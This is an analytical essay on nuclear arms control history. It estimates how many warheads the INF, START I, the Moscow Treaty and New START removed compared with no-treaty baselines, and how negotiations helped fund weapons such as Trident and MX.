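Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, was responsible for the January 1986 Soviet plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, which included removing INF missiles from Europe. A year after the INF Treaty, American intelligence agencies wrote that the treaty reflected a marked change in Soviet political attitudes. However, they expected Moscow to avoid arms control positions that would leave it with strategic forces its leaders considered less capable of waging nuclear war.

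But the Soviet military still had an interest in these missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton think Akhromeyev's plan was meant to keep the Soviet advantage in conventional forces while removing Western nuclear weapons from Europe, above all the Pershing II. Moscow would have had less to offer in exchange if it had scrapped the SS-20s on its own. NATO officials, writing in secret in 1981, also took the SS-20s seriously, because Soviet strategy called for destroying the alliance's nuclear forces early in a war.

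The SS-23 is the best evidence that the treaty eliminated weapons the Soviet military wanted to keep. It was one of the army's most advanced missiles, and Soviet officers maintained that its range was below 500 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty. Gorbachev gave up all 239 anyway, going further than Akhromeyev had intended. If the Soviet government had only been recording cuts it had already decided on, it would not have included a new missile over its generals' objections.

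Gorbachev's rise to power helped bring about the treaty, but the missiles might have stayed without it. He could have frozen the SS-20 force and left it in place, as he did with most of the long-range force. My best estimate is that, at the end of 1991, the treaty had reduced deployed warheads by about 1,200 on Soviet SS-20s, up to 400 on shorter-range Soviet missiles, and between 108 and 572 on American missiles. These warheads were taken off their missiles but not destroyed, and the withdrawals of 1991 would soon have removed many of them anyway.

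## START I, the unilateral cuts of 1991 and the end of New START

President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991, after nine years of talks. It was the first agreement in force to cap the warheads on long-range weapons. Over the next ten years both sides cut those warheads by more than 40 percent under the treaty's counting rules. It is hard to tell how much of that reduction the treaty caused, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing. In the autumn of 1991 Bush and Gorbachev began large cuts in short-range weapons without a treaty, so the two methods can be compared.

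### Limits and counting rules

START I entered into force in December 1994 and gave the parties seven years to get down to its limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* lists the main ones:

- 1,600 delivery vehicles
- 6,000 accountable warheads
- 4,900 accountable warheads on ballistic missiles
- 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy ICBMs, which only the Soviet Union had

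The treaty also capped throw-weight, the payload each side's missiles could carry, at 3,600 tonnes. The State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001) lists about 5,930 tonnes for the former Soviet states and 2,177 for the United States in 1994, so only the former Soviet states had to make cuts to meet this limit.

Under START I, each missile counted as a fixed number of warheads, set by its type. The rules for bombers were much looser. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. The first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though a B-52 could carry 20. The first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight each, though they could carry 16.

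START counted bombers as carrying far fewer weapons than they could. Reischauer (1991), the director of the Congressional Budget Office, described to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a force that the United States might keep under the treaty. It included 267 bombers able to carry 5,578 weapons, which the treaty would have counted as 1,122. The whole force had 10,455 warheads, which would have been counted as 5,999.

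Other estimates of the real American force under the treaty were lower. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) cites a Soviet analysis that estimated 8,336 American and 7,380 Soviet warheads, and American officials who expected about 9,500 and 7,000. In all of these estimates, both forces were well above 6,000 warheads.

The next table gives the accountable forces. Its figures for September 1990 and July 2001 come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*, and those for December 2001, the treaty's deadline, come from the State Department. The Soviet columns for 2001 include 13 missile silos that were still standing in Ukraine in July.

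| | Limit | US 1990 | US July 2001 | US Dec 2001 | Soviet 1990 | Ex-Soviet July 2001 | Ex-Soviet Dec 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 1,299 | 1,238 | 2,500 | 1,211 | 1,140 |
| Accountable warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 7,013 | 5,949 | 10,271 | 5,988 | 5,520 |
| On ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 5,695 | 4,812 | 9,416 | 5,362 | 4,900 |

Five months before the deadline, both sides were over the limit of 4,900 missile warheads, and the United States was also more than 1,000 over the limit on total warheads. Both sides met both limits in time. The December figures for the former Soviet side were an American projection, but the projected total is within two warheads of the 5,518 that Russia announced. The projection puts missile warheads at exactly 4,900, which suggests that Russia cut only as far as the treaty required.

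The rush of reductions in 2001 is good evidence that START I set the timetable, but weaker evidence that it changed how many usable weapons each side had. The treaty kept counting a launcher until its owner destroyed it, even if the launcher was empty, so part of the rush was demolition of equipment already out of use.

### What the United States would have kept

Reischauer's testimony contains the best no-treaty baseline for the American force. In early 1991 the United States had about 12,900 strategic warheads. Under the administration's plan at the time, the number would have fallen to about 11,500 without START, because the Pentagon was retiring old missiles and submarines faster than it was buying new ones. With the treaty, it would have fallen to about 10,500. By this baseline, START reduced the planned force by about 1,000 warheads and 150 missiles.

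Reischauer warned that the plan may have been written with START in mind. If so, an older plan is a better baseline. In January 1990 the administration had wanted 132 B-2 stealth bombers instead of 75, at least 23 Trident submarines instead of 18, and more of the old single-warhead Minuteman IIs. The budget office assumed 18 weapons on each B-2 and 192 warheads on each Trident submarine, so the extra bombers and submarines alone would have carried almost 2,000 warheads.

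| Baseline | US strategic warheads | Apparent effect of START |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of January 1990 | at least 13,500 | at least 3,000 |
| Force of early 1991 | 12,850 | 2,400 |
| Plan of September 1991 | 11,534 | 1,080 |

The January 1990 plan is probably too high to serve as a no-treaty baseline, because between the two plans the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact alliance fell apart and Congress pressed for lower defence spending. Reischauer accepted that fiscal pressure could explain some of the cuts.

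The cancelled programmes help to separate the causes of the cuts. The United States ended up with 20 nuclear-armed B-2s, not the 75 or 132 once planned. START cannot have been the main reason, because it counted each B-2 as a single warhead. Cancelling 55 of the planned 75 freed only 55 of the 6,000 accountable warheads the treaty allowed, but removed 990 real ones. Bush stopped the programme in January 1992 because the aircraft was expensive and the Soviet Union, which it was built to attack, had ceased to exist weeks earlier.

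The Midgetman, a small mobile ICBM with one warhead, is a less clear case. The Pentagon had planned for 500, and Bush cancelled it at the same time as the later B-2s. START would have made the missile more awkward to deploy, since each one counted as a delivery vehicle and a warhead under the treaty's limits. The budget office assumed that the Air Force would have to remove warheads from older missiles and retire some of those missiles to make room. Still, START allowed the Midgetman and did not require its cancellation.

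These two cancellations removed about 1,500 warheads from the 1991 plan, more than the 1,000 or so that Reischauer credited to the treaty. The budget also explains which cuts were made. Complying with START would have saved at most a few hundred million dollars a year out of about $50 billion, while dropping the bigger plan of January 1990 saved nearly $7 billion. Most of the money was in new bombers, missiles and submarines, so a government short of money had a strong reason to cancel them but only a slight reason to take warheads off missiles it already owned.

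By the late 1990s START I was probably keeping American forces larger than they would otherwise have been. In the defence bill for 1998, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to cut forces below START I levels until START II took effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2002) explains. Congress wanted to give the Russian parliament a reason to approve START II. It renewed the bar for three more years, while the Clinton administration tried to loosen it because keeping ageing weapons was becoming expensive.

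### Why the Soviet force shrank

For Russia, the break-up of the Soviet Union mattered more than any plan. It left 104 SS-18s in Kazakhstan, and 130 SS-19s and 46 SS-24s in Ukraine. Those missiles had 2,280 accountable warheads, which explains part of the fall in Russia's total.

| Source of the fall, September 1990 to July 2001 | Accountable warheads |
|---|---|
| ICBMs stationed in Ukraine and Kazakhstan | 2,280 |
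| Six of the oldest missile types (SS-11, SS-13, SS-17, SS-N-6, SS-N-8, SS-N-17) | 1,002 |
| All other weapons, after subtracting new ones | 1,131 |
| **Total fall in Russia's count** | **4,413** |

Moscow would have retired the old types without a treaty. Several dated from the 1960s and early 1970s, and it was already replacing them when it signed. They account for two-thirds of the fall in delivery vehicles but less than a quarter of the fall in warheads, because most carried only one warhead.

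The third row is the most that START could have removed from Russia's own newer forces by July 2001, and Russia's lack of money must explain some of that reduction. Russia still had 166 SS-18s that month, 12 more than the treaty would allow in December. If Russia had given up on the missile, it would have scrapped more of them sooner, so the limit of 154 probably did constrain it for a short time.

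By January 2005, Russia's force as a whole was far below both of START I's main ceilings. The State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) lists 981 delivery vehicles and 4,732 accountable warheads. Russia was retiring old weapons and building few new ones, and the treaty no longer had much effect on the size of its force.

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2002 that many experts expected this decay to leave Russia with only 1,000 to 1,500 warheads by the end of the decade. Russia in fact had about 2,600 deployed in 2010. Extending the service lives of Soviet missiles turned out to be practical, so how fast Russia's ageing weapons left service was partly Moscow's choice. armscontrol.ru's *The Russian Strategic Forces*, an early assessment, had called life extension one of Russia's most cost-effective options and judged that most of its systems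 could serve for at least several years beyond 2008.

The American forecasts of the 1980s do not help here, because they were for a state that no longer existed.

For the two countries together, the end of the Cold War and the Soviet collapse explain most of the fall in warheads. Among newer weapons on each side, START I probably removed more than 1,000 accountable or deployed warheads, and it made both governments complete their reductions by a fixed date.

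### The cuts made without a treaty

On 27 September 1991, eight weeks after signing START I, Bush announced on television that the United States would give up most of its short-range nuclear weapons whatever Moscow did. He invited Gorbachev to do the same. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) lists the main US pledges: to eliminate all ground-launched tactical weapons, take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut the stock of gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Bush also took the 450 Minuteman IIs off alert and cancelled the plan to move MX missiles on railway cars.

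Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He promised to destroy all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear landmines and warheads for tactical missiles, to take naval tactical weapons off ships and submarines, and to remove anti-aircraft warheads from their units and destroy some of them. He also took more than 500 long-range missiles off alert. Bush announced further steps in January 1992, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, replied the next day.

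Hard-line officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Bush acted because American officials feared that Soviet tactical weapons, scattered over hundreds of sites in several republics, might be lost, sold or used without orders. They hoped that an American withdrawal would lead Moscow to collect its own weapons. Short-range weapons in Europe had also lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact collapsed.

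The United States acted quickly. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes B-1 crews in North Dakota taxiing their aircraft out of the alert area on the morning after the speech. By evening the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years. By the end of 1993, American tactical weapons had left the affected bases and ships. In a later paper with the same title, Koch (2018) calculates that the American stockpile fell by 50 percent between 1990 and 1994, the largest cut in so short a time in the country's nuclear history.

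Reischauer's testimony also gives a baseline for these cuts, and it shows how quickly a baseline could become outdated in 1991. He testified on 25 September, two days before Bush's speech, and his tables assumed that the United States would keep about 10,000 short-range warheads with or without START, including roughly 2,000 artillery shells and 3,900 naval weapons. In his speech, Bush promised to scrap the shells and bring the naval weapons ashore. Reischauer's estimate of START's effect on long-range forces came from the same planning documents, so it should be treated with the same caution.

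The two methods differ most in what each side could know about the other.

| | START I | Initiatives of 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to agree | nine years | a matter of weeks |
| Time to carry out | seven years from entry into force | about two years for the US, up to six for Russia |
| Text | 290 pages, with 124 definitions | presidential speeches |
| Inspections and data exchange | yes | none |
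| Effect on withdrawn weapons | owners had to destroy surplus launchers by set procedures | owners decided what to destroy or store |

Under START, the parties exchanged figures on the number, type and location of their weapons twice a year and inspected each other's bases at short notice. They also stopped encrypting the radio data from missile tests and shared it, which settled one of the main disputes over SALT II. American inspectors could watch the production of Russian mobile missiles.

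The 1991 initiatives included no verification measures. The Congressional Research Service found little public data on how many weapons either country had eliminated or kept, particularly for Russia. Some Russian army and air force units kept tactical weapons until 1996 or 1997, and outsiders could not check how many Russia later dismantled. Thirty-five years after the initiatives, Knox still has to use an outside estimate of 1,477 Russian non-strategic warheads.

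The unilateral initiatives of 1991 removed far more warheads than START did, in a fraction of the time, but the weapons were different. That autumn, Washington and Moscow both already wanted to get rid of most of their short-range weapons, so they had little need for a treaty. Neither government offered to give up its best long-range missiles unilaterally. The initiatives also drew on trust that the INF Treaty and START had helped to build, though fear of loose weapons might have been enough by itself.

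### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

START I's strongest claim to credit is that it helped settle what would happen to the Soviet arsenal, which at the end of 1991 was spread over four independent states. Its negotiators had not foreseen this role. Without a settlement, Ukraine would have had more long-range warheads on its soil than Britain, France and China together had in their arsenals.

On 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made them all parties to START I. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons, and all three did. By the end of 1996 every warhead in the three countries had gone to Russia, and the destruction of the silos and bombers followed under START's rules.

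START by itself would not have removed all 2,280 warheads on the missiles in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, so they cannot all be counted as an effect of the treaty. The treaty required the former Soviet Union as a whole to come down to 6,000 warheads, and in November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament approved it on terms that would have eliminated only 42 percent of the warheads in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give up the rest under a separate deal in January 1994. In return, Russia promised to supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations, and the United States offered money and joined Russia in promising to respect Ukraine's borders.

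Ukraine might have given up the warheads on its territory even without START, because Russia controlled the launch codes, Ukraine had no industry to maintain the warheads, and both Washington and Moscow wanted them removed. Kazakhstan and Belarus very probably would have given up theirs.

Even so, the treaty helped a good deal in getting the weapons out of the three states. It gave them formal standing as successors to the Soviet Union, which mattered to new governments, and it supplied ready-made procedures for destroying missiles and proving they had been destroyed. It also gave Washington and Moscow a reason to keep pressing, because START could not enter into force until all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine did so in December 1994, and START took effect the same day. If the treaty sped up the removal by even a few years, that mattered more than the thousand or so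 warheads it removed elsewhere.

START I also made cuts hard to undo. It required governments to destroy the silos of scrapped missiles, so a government that wanted to bring a missile back had to build a new silo. A government could also leave a missile in place and remove some of its warheads, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that only 1,250 warheads could drop out of the count in this way. This limited how many warheads either side could put back quickly. The second Bush administration refused to include such rules in the next treaty, which suggests that they did restrict governments.

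### START and American primacy

Cameron reads START I as an American victory, whereas the usual account is that both governments wanted strategic stability, a balance in which neither gains by striking first. Cameron argues that each used the phrase for its own ends and that the American version won. Washington described Soviet heavy missiles as uniquely destabilising because they could destroy silos and were easy to destroy. It played down the threat that its own new submarine missiles, cruise missiles and stealth bombers could pose to Soviet silos.

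The evidence is a comparison of each side's opening position in 1985 with the treaty of 1991:

- Missile defence: Moscow wanted new limits on it as a condition of any cuts, and got none.
- Heavy ICBMs: Moscow wanted no special cuts, and agreed to halve the SS-18s.
- Air-launched cruise missiles: Moscow wanted to ban them, and accepted rules that counted about half of them.
- Sea-launched cruise missiles: Moscow wanted to ban them, and settled for a promise outside the treaty, with no checks, that neither side would deploy more than 880 nuclear ones.
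- Mobile ICBMs: Washington wanted to ban them, and allowed up to 1,100 warheads on them, with limits on where they could go.

A private Soviet analysis said the American proposals would mean the expensive destruction of the Soviet force structure but leave the American one untouched. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately told Reagan much the same: "We want to affect their force structure."

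Gorbachev knew how uneven the trade was, but he thought small advantages meant nothing when each side could destroy the other. He also wanted to spend less on weapons and save his economic reforms, and by the summer of 1991 he hoped for Western aid. Some Soviet officials had their own reasons to agree. Foreign ministry experts believed that a force that relied on missiles in silos was too vulnerable, and the air force hoped that generous rules for bombers would bring it more cruise missiles.

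The argument has weak points. Those foreign ministry experts were probably right about the silos, so a treaty that pushed Moscow towards mobile missiles and submarines also served a Soviet interest. Two months after signing the treaty, Bush withdrew the nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles that his negotiators had refused to limit. The Soviet collapse also contributed far more to American superiority in the 1990s than any counting rule did.

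On force levels, though, Cameron's account fits the other evidence. The rules were loose where the United States was strong, so START reduced the American force by only about 1,000 warheads. The sharpest limit fell on the SS-18, which the Soviet Union had been modernising since 1988 and would not have halved by choice. The Soviet collapse then brought about much of this reduction anyway. Once the 104 missiles in Kazakhstan were gone, Russia had 204 left and needed to remove only 50 more to meet the limit.

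### START II and the Moscow Treaty

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads, counted bombers by what they carried, and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it when the United States left the ABM Treaty.

Both countries were below START II's warhead ceiling by 2010, even though the treaty never entered into force. But Russia kept its MIRVed ICBMs, which the treaty would have banned, and built new ones. The treaty's failure thus clearly affected the kind of missiles that carried the warheads, with no visible effect on the number of warheads.

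The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 had as little effect as any agreement in this history, at least on the American side. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, with or without Russia. Vladimir Putin wanted a treaty, and six months later the two men signed one of about three pages with the same numbers. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reports that Washington rejected any limits or counting rules that would have required it to eliminate the missiles, bombers and warheads it took out of service.

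Woolf points out that Russia gained a formal equality it was struggling to pay for, and that a lack of money was forcing it to retire its Soviet weapons anyway. The treaty set no limits on reserve warheads, so the United States could keep the warheads it removed from its missiles. Much of the current American capacity to put warheads back on missiles dates from those years.

### New START and its expiry

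New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, restored inspections and definitions. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. To win Senate approval, Obama promised more money for nuclear weapons. According to Woolf, the limits fitted what the Pentagon had already decided it needed, and Russia was already below 700 delivery vehicles. The most visible American change was that the Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines.

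Later data suggest that the limits were tighter than they looked in 2010. In September 2022, when the two sides last published full figures, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit. But as with the Soviet MIRVed ICBMs under SALT II, these totals do not show whether either government wanted more. Knox notes that both countries planned their new weapons for the levels New START allowed.

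Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine. It stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limits, and the State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but did not take it up, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

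What followed is unclear. In a podcast two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a press report that American and Russian envoys had reached a handshake deal in Abu Dhabi to stay within the limits for six months while they talked. There was no text and no way to check. If the deal existed, it produced no negotiations. In the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), non-governmental groups said that no treaty or mutual understanding limited the two arsenals. They also said that many in the American nuclear establishment were lobbying to add warheads to ICBMs, with China's buildup in mind.

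Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said New START ended because Washington was ready to use its spare capacity for more warheads, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a new kind of arms control that includes China.

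Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026 and issued a short declaration. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it set no limits and no date for negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had signed a stronger statement in 2022, and that the five already had a forum for such a dialogue, which has produced no arms control since 2010. The meeting did bring China's leader into discussions on nuclear weapons with the American and Russian leaders, which earlier American governments had not managed.

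### Why ten months is a weak test

If New START was holding back the United States or Russia, that country's force should now grow. Both could put stored warheads on the missiles and bombers they already have. Just before the treaty expired, Knox estimated how many each could add.

| | Deployed | Could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers | 300 | 480 | weeks |
| US submarines | 970 | 950 | about six months |
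| US ICBMs | 400 | 400 | several years |
| Russian bombers | 200 | 386 | weeks |
| Russian submarines | 640 | 352 | months |
| Russian ICBMs | 878 | 376 | years |

The United States could therefore increase its deployed warheads from about 1,670 to 3,500, and Russia from about 1,720 to 2,830. Some analysts think Russia could add thousands more, because its factories can produce many more new warheads than American factories can.

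By these figures, the United States has already had time to add more than 1,400 warheads to its submarines and bomber bases. If its force has stayed level, that would be some evidence of what Washington wants, but outsiders cannot see whether it has. Crews load submarine missiles out of sight, and no inspector now counts the warheads. Lewis said in February that he would not be surprised if American submarines went back to sea with more warheads, and that the Russians would not know.

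Level forces would still not prove that the limits had no effect. Either government may be waiting to see whether talks begin, since uploading warheads now would weaken its case for blaming the other. Plans also change slowly. Both countries are partway through replacing missiles and submarines that they sized for New START, and any order to build more would take years to produce new weapons, just as the US Army's new launcher took years to appear after the INF Treaty ended.

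An increase in warheads would be just as hard to interpret. The American officials who want more warheads mostly cite China, which was never a party to New START. If the United States adds several hundred warheads in 2027, the end of the treaty will have made that legal, but if the treaty had still been in force, the government might have withdrawn from it to add them in response to the same Chinese buildup.

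## Weapons programmes that negotiations helped to fund

Most of the baselines so far assume that Washington and Moscow negotiated but failed to agree. If they had never negotiated, there might have been fewer weapons, because American officials sometimes used the talks to win money for new ones. The Nixon administration persuaded Congress to keep funding the Safeguard missile defence system by presenting it as something to trade, and NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles in Europe depended partly on its accompanying offer of talks.

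Negotiations can lead to more weapons in two ways. A government may fund a weapon as a bargaining chip, which it means to give up in return for a concession. It may also promise new weapons to its own generals or legislators to win their support for a treaty.

### Chips and payments

A weapon funded as a bargaining chip stays in the arsenal if negotiators never offer it or the armed forces become unwilling to give it up. It adds no weapons in the long run only if the other side accepts the trade. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, points out that supporters of a new weapon often present it both as proof of American commitment and as something to give away, and that it cannot be both.

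Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, explain payments with a model of a president, the senators whose votes decide the outcome, and a defence specialist in the Senate whom the others trust. Each politician weighs military spending against everything else the country could buy:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on its forces, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about having the upper hand abroad. The politician's preferred value of *m* is √(gf) − f. If the rival spends 10 percent of its resources, a hawk with a *g* of 0.9 wants to spend 20 percent, while a dove with a *g* of 0.4 wants to spend 10 percent.

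Suppose the country already spends 20 percent on defence. A dovish president would like to halve this even if the rival cut nothing, so senators learn little when that president assures them a treaty is safe. They will believe a hawkish specialist, who can therefore demand more spending in return for endorsing the treaty. If the treaty cuts spending by 5 percentage points and the specialist will accept a cut of at most 3, the president has to add at least 2 points elsewhere, usually on weapons the treaty does not limit. Hawkish presidents can add less because senators already trust them on defence.

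In this example the country still spends less than it would have without a treaty. A payment adds weapons overall only if it exceeds the real cut. This can happen when the treaty's limits are not binding, or when the government keeps the new weapons after the treaty fails.

### Trident and the cruise missile after SALT I

The Trident submarine began as the Undersea Long-range Missile System (ULMS), which the Navy wanted to replace its Polaris boats. The programme was well under way before the Interim Agreement. Nixon discussed a new submarine with aides in late 1971 and asked for extra money in the 1973 budget before the talks ended. According to *Overkill Is Not Enough*, an article from the time, Melvin Laird told a television interviewer in February that he saw no reason to associate ULMS with SALT.

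The White House also shaped the agreement to preserve the ULMS submarine. The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* transcribes a tape made during the talks. Nixon asked whether a deal would mean that ULMS and similar programmes "go out the window". Kissinger said no, but expected "a tougher time" because the Navy would have to fit its new boats into the rules on replacing old ones. He then told Laird that "we must have an agreement that preserves the ULMS", and Laird agreed.

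Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless made modernisation a condition of their support at the last minute. The administration promised them investment in Trident and the B-1 bomber, and other increases in the defence budget. Kreps and colleagues do not think Nixon gave up much by doing this, and they quote Kissinger's later remark that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". The Senate approved the Interim Agreement by 88 votes to 2.

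SALT I probably helped to protect Trident's schedule in Congress. A later Nixon budget included $1.3 billion to keep accelerating the programme, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The administration wanted new weapons as "bargaining chips" and argued that they might be even more necessary if the talks failed. Weapons that the government wanted whether or not the talks succeeded had little value as bargaining chips. The Navy hoped to have the first boats in 1978, but none entered service until 1981.

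The long-range sea-launched cruise missile is more plausibly a product of SALT I. In June 1972, a few weeks after the signing, Laird asked Congress for about $20 million to begin developing one. The Interim Agreement did not limit cruise missiles, so the new missile could add nuclear weapons at sea without using up any of the permitted launchers. The Pentagon set the condition, as it had with Trident, but this time the money was for a weapon that the Navy was not yet developing.

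In 1973 Kissinger urged the Pentagon to keep developing long-range cruise missiles so that he would have something to trade in the next round of talks. By Gerald Ford's presidency, the Navy no longer wanted to trade its missile, the Tomahawk. In an account published by the Naval Submarine League, the Navy's member of the Joint Chiefs recalls warning that the service would "definitely oppose" an agreement that gave it up, because Navy ships and submarines needed a weapon they could fire from a distance.

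SALT II restricted the Tomahawk missile only through a temporary protocol, which was due to end in 1981, before the missile was ready. In early 1979 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to the defence secretary, Harold Brown, that they would still prefer to drop the protocol. They conceded that it had little practical effect in the near term, but feared that negotiators would extend it. The Navy eventually received about 350 nuclear Tomahawks.

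The United States might have built cruise missiles even without SALT I. Small jet engines and better guidance were making them practical, and the Soviet Navy already had shorter-range ones. But the request came within weeks of the agreement, and Kissinger stepped in when the Pentagon's interest was weak. The talks therefore probably brought the programme forward by some years. They may have been necessary for it, but showing that would require Navy budget plans from before May 1972.

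### MX before the Vienna summit

The Air Force had been working on the MX, a large ICBM with ten warheads, since the early 1970s. President Carter cut its funding soon after taking office, but his negotiators still protected it. In 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a memo on the SALT II talks that referred to keeping open the option of an MX before 1985. Carter underlined the phrase and wrote "true" beside it, according to the notes to Brzezinski's *Memorandum*.

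Carter could have chosen not to build the MX missile. The Defense Department's *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options* (30 April 1979) included an option with Trident missiles and air-launched cruise missiles but no improvement to the ICBM force. The National Security Council discussed strategic arms policy on 4 and 5 June. On 8 June, ten days before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the White House announced that the United States would build the MX at full scale.

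The timing and the likely Senate vote both suggest that the treaty played a part. According to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 50 senators for the treaty or leaning that way, 30 against or likely to be, and 20 undecided. Carter needed 67 votes, so he had to win 17 of the 20 undecided senators.

The Chiefs had set out their terms in the memo to Brown. They wanted the president to declare publicly that SALT II would not prevent the United States from moving MX missiles among many shelters, and they warned that the treaty was not "a substitute for modernization programs". Brown apparently decided not to forward the memo to Carter. A Pentagon official wrote anonymously the same year that the administration had won the Chiefs' support through a "silent bargaining process".

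The administration denied that it was planning defence increases to win votes for the treaty. In spring 1979 it maintained that the increases "would still be needed without" SALT, and that many more would be needed if there were no treaty, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. This was at least partly true of the MX, because new Soviet missiles were making the Minuteman silos vulnerable, a problem the treaty neither caused nor solved.

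SALT II may have affected the size of the MX missile more than the decision to build it, because a smaller missile would also have used up the one new type of ICBM that the treaty allowed. The White House's *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision on Deployment* (1979) stressed that the full-scale version was "permitted under SALT II" and said that the number deployed could depend on progress in SALT III. This made the MX a possible bargaining chip before it was built.

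In September 1979 Carter announced a plan for 200 MX missiles, which would have carried 2,000 warheads. In 1981 Reagan dropped the plan to house them in shelters, and Congress later limited the force to 50 missiles in existing silos. Each MX replaced a Minuteman III with three warheads, so the net gain was 350 warheads.

Reagan's officials also defended the MX as a bargaining chip. In 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended putting the missile in silos despite their vulnerability, partly to win cuts in Soviet heavy missiles. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, thinks the plan worked and that the growing American missile force helped persuade Moscow to accept START I.

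Woolf disagrees, writing that the MX "never really served as a bargaining chip" in the START I talks. She finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel it, and START's limits did not restrain it. American defence spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, but the negotiators made no progress in that period. The United States did agree to give up the missile in START II, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the Pentagon had lost interest in it. Woolf's argument is stronger on the MX, because a weapon can serve as a bargaining chip only if its owner is willing to give it up. Maurer could still be right that the missile worried Moscow, but only Soviet records could show that it changed the Soviet position.

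Carter faced a second demand, for more defence spending in general. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom others followed on military matters, said he would support SALT II only if the defence budget rose substantially. In August 1979 he and two colleagues asked for real growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, while Carter had proposed 3 percent. Carter resisted through the autumn but announced growth of about 4 percent on 12 December. He later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to get the money.

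The extra percentage point was worth over $1 billion a year, and Carter did not get the treaty in return. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which would have raised the defence budget anyway. SALT II therefore probably brought this increase forward by only a few weeks.

### The price of New START

Congress set its terms for New START before the negotiators had finished. A defence law that Obama signed in October 2009 required him to send the Senate a ten-year plan for maintaining nuclear weapons along with any successor to START I. In February 2010, two months before the treaty was signed, the administration asked for almost 10 percent more for the warhead laboratories and factories. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the plan that accompanied the treaty in May proposed $80 billion for the laboratories and factories over ten years and another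 $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. Linton Brooks, who had run the warhead programme under George W. Bush, said he would "have killed for that budget".

Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, wanted more money. He denied setting a price but said in August that the commitment he sought could cost up to $10 billion extra, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). In November the administration added $4.1 billion. Kyl withdrew his support anyway, but Obama kept the offer open and won over another Republican, Bob Corker. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2010) two days before the vote, Obama put the ten-year total at over $85 billion. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26.

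Congress had provided about $6.4 billion for the warhead laboratories and factories in 2010. Ten years at that level would have come to $64 billion, or about $71 billion with 2 percent annual inflation. The plan therefore provided about $14 billion to $21 billion more than continued funding at the 2010 level. Some of that increase would have come without a treaty, because the laboratories were old and officials of both parties wanted to repair them. Of the increase, the $4.1 billion clearly came from Kyl's bargaining.

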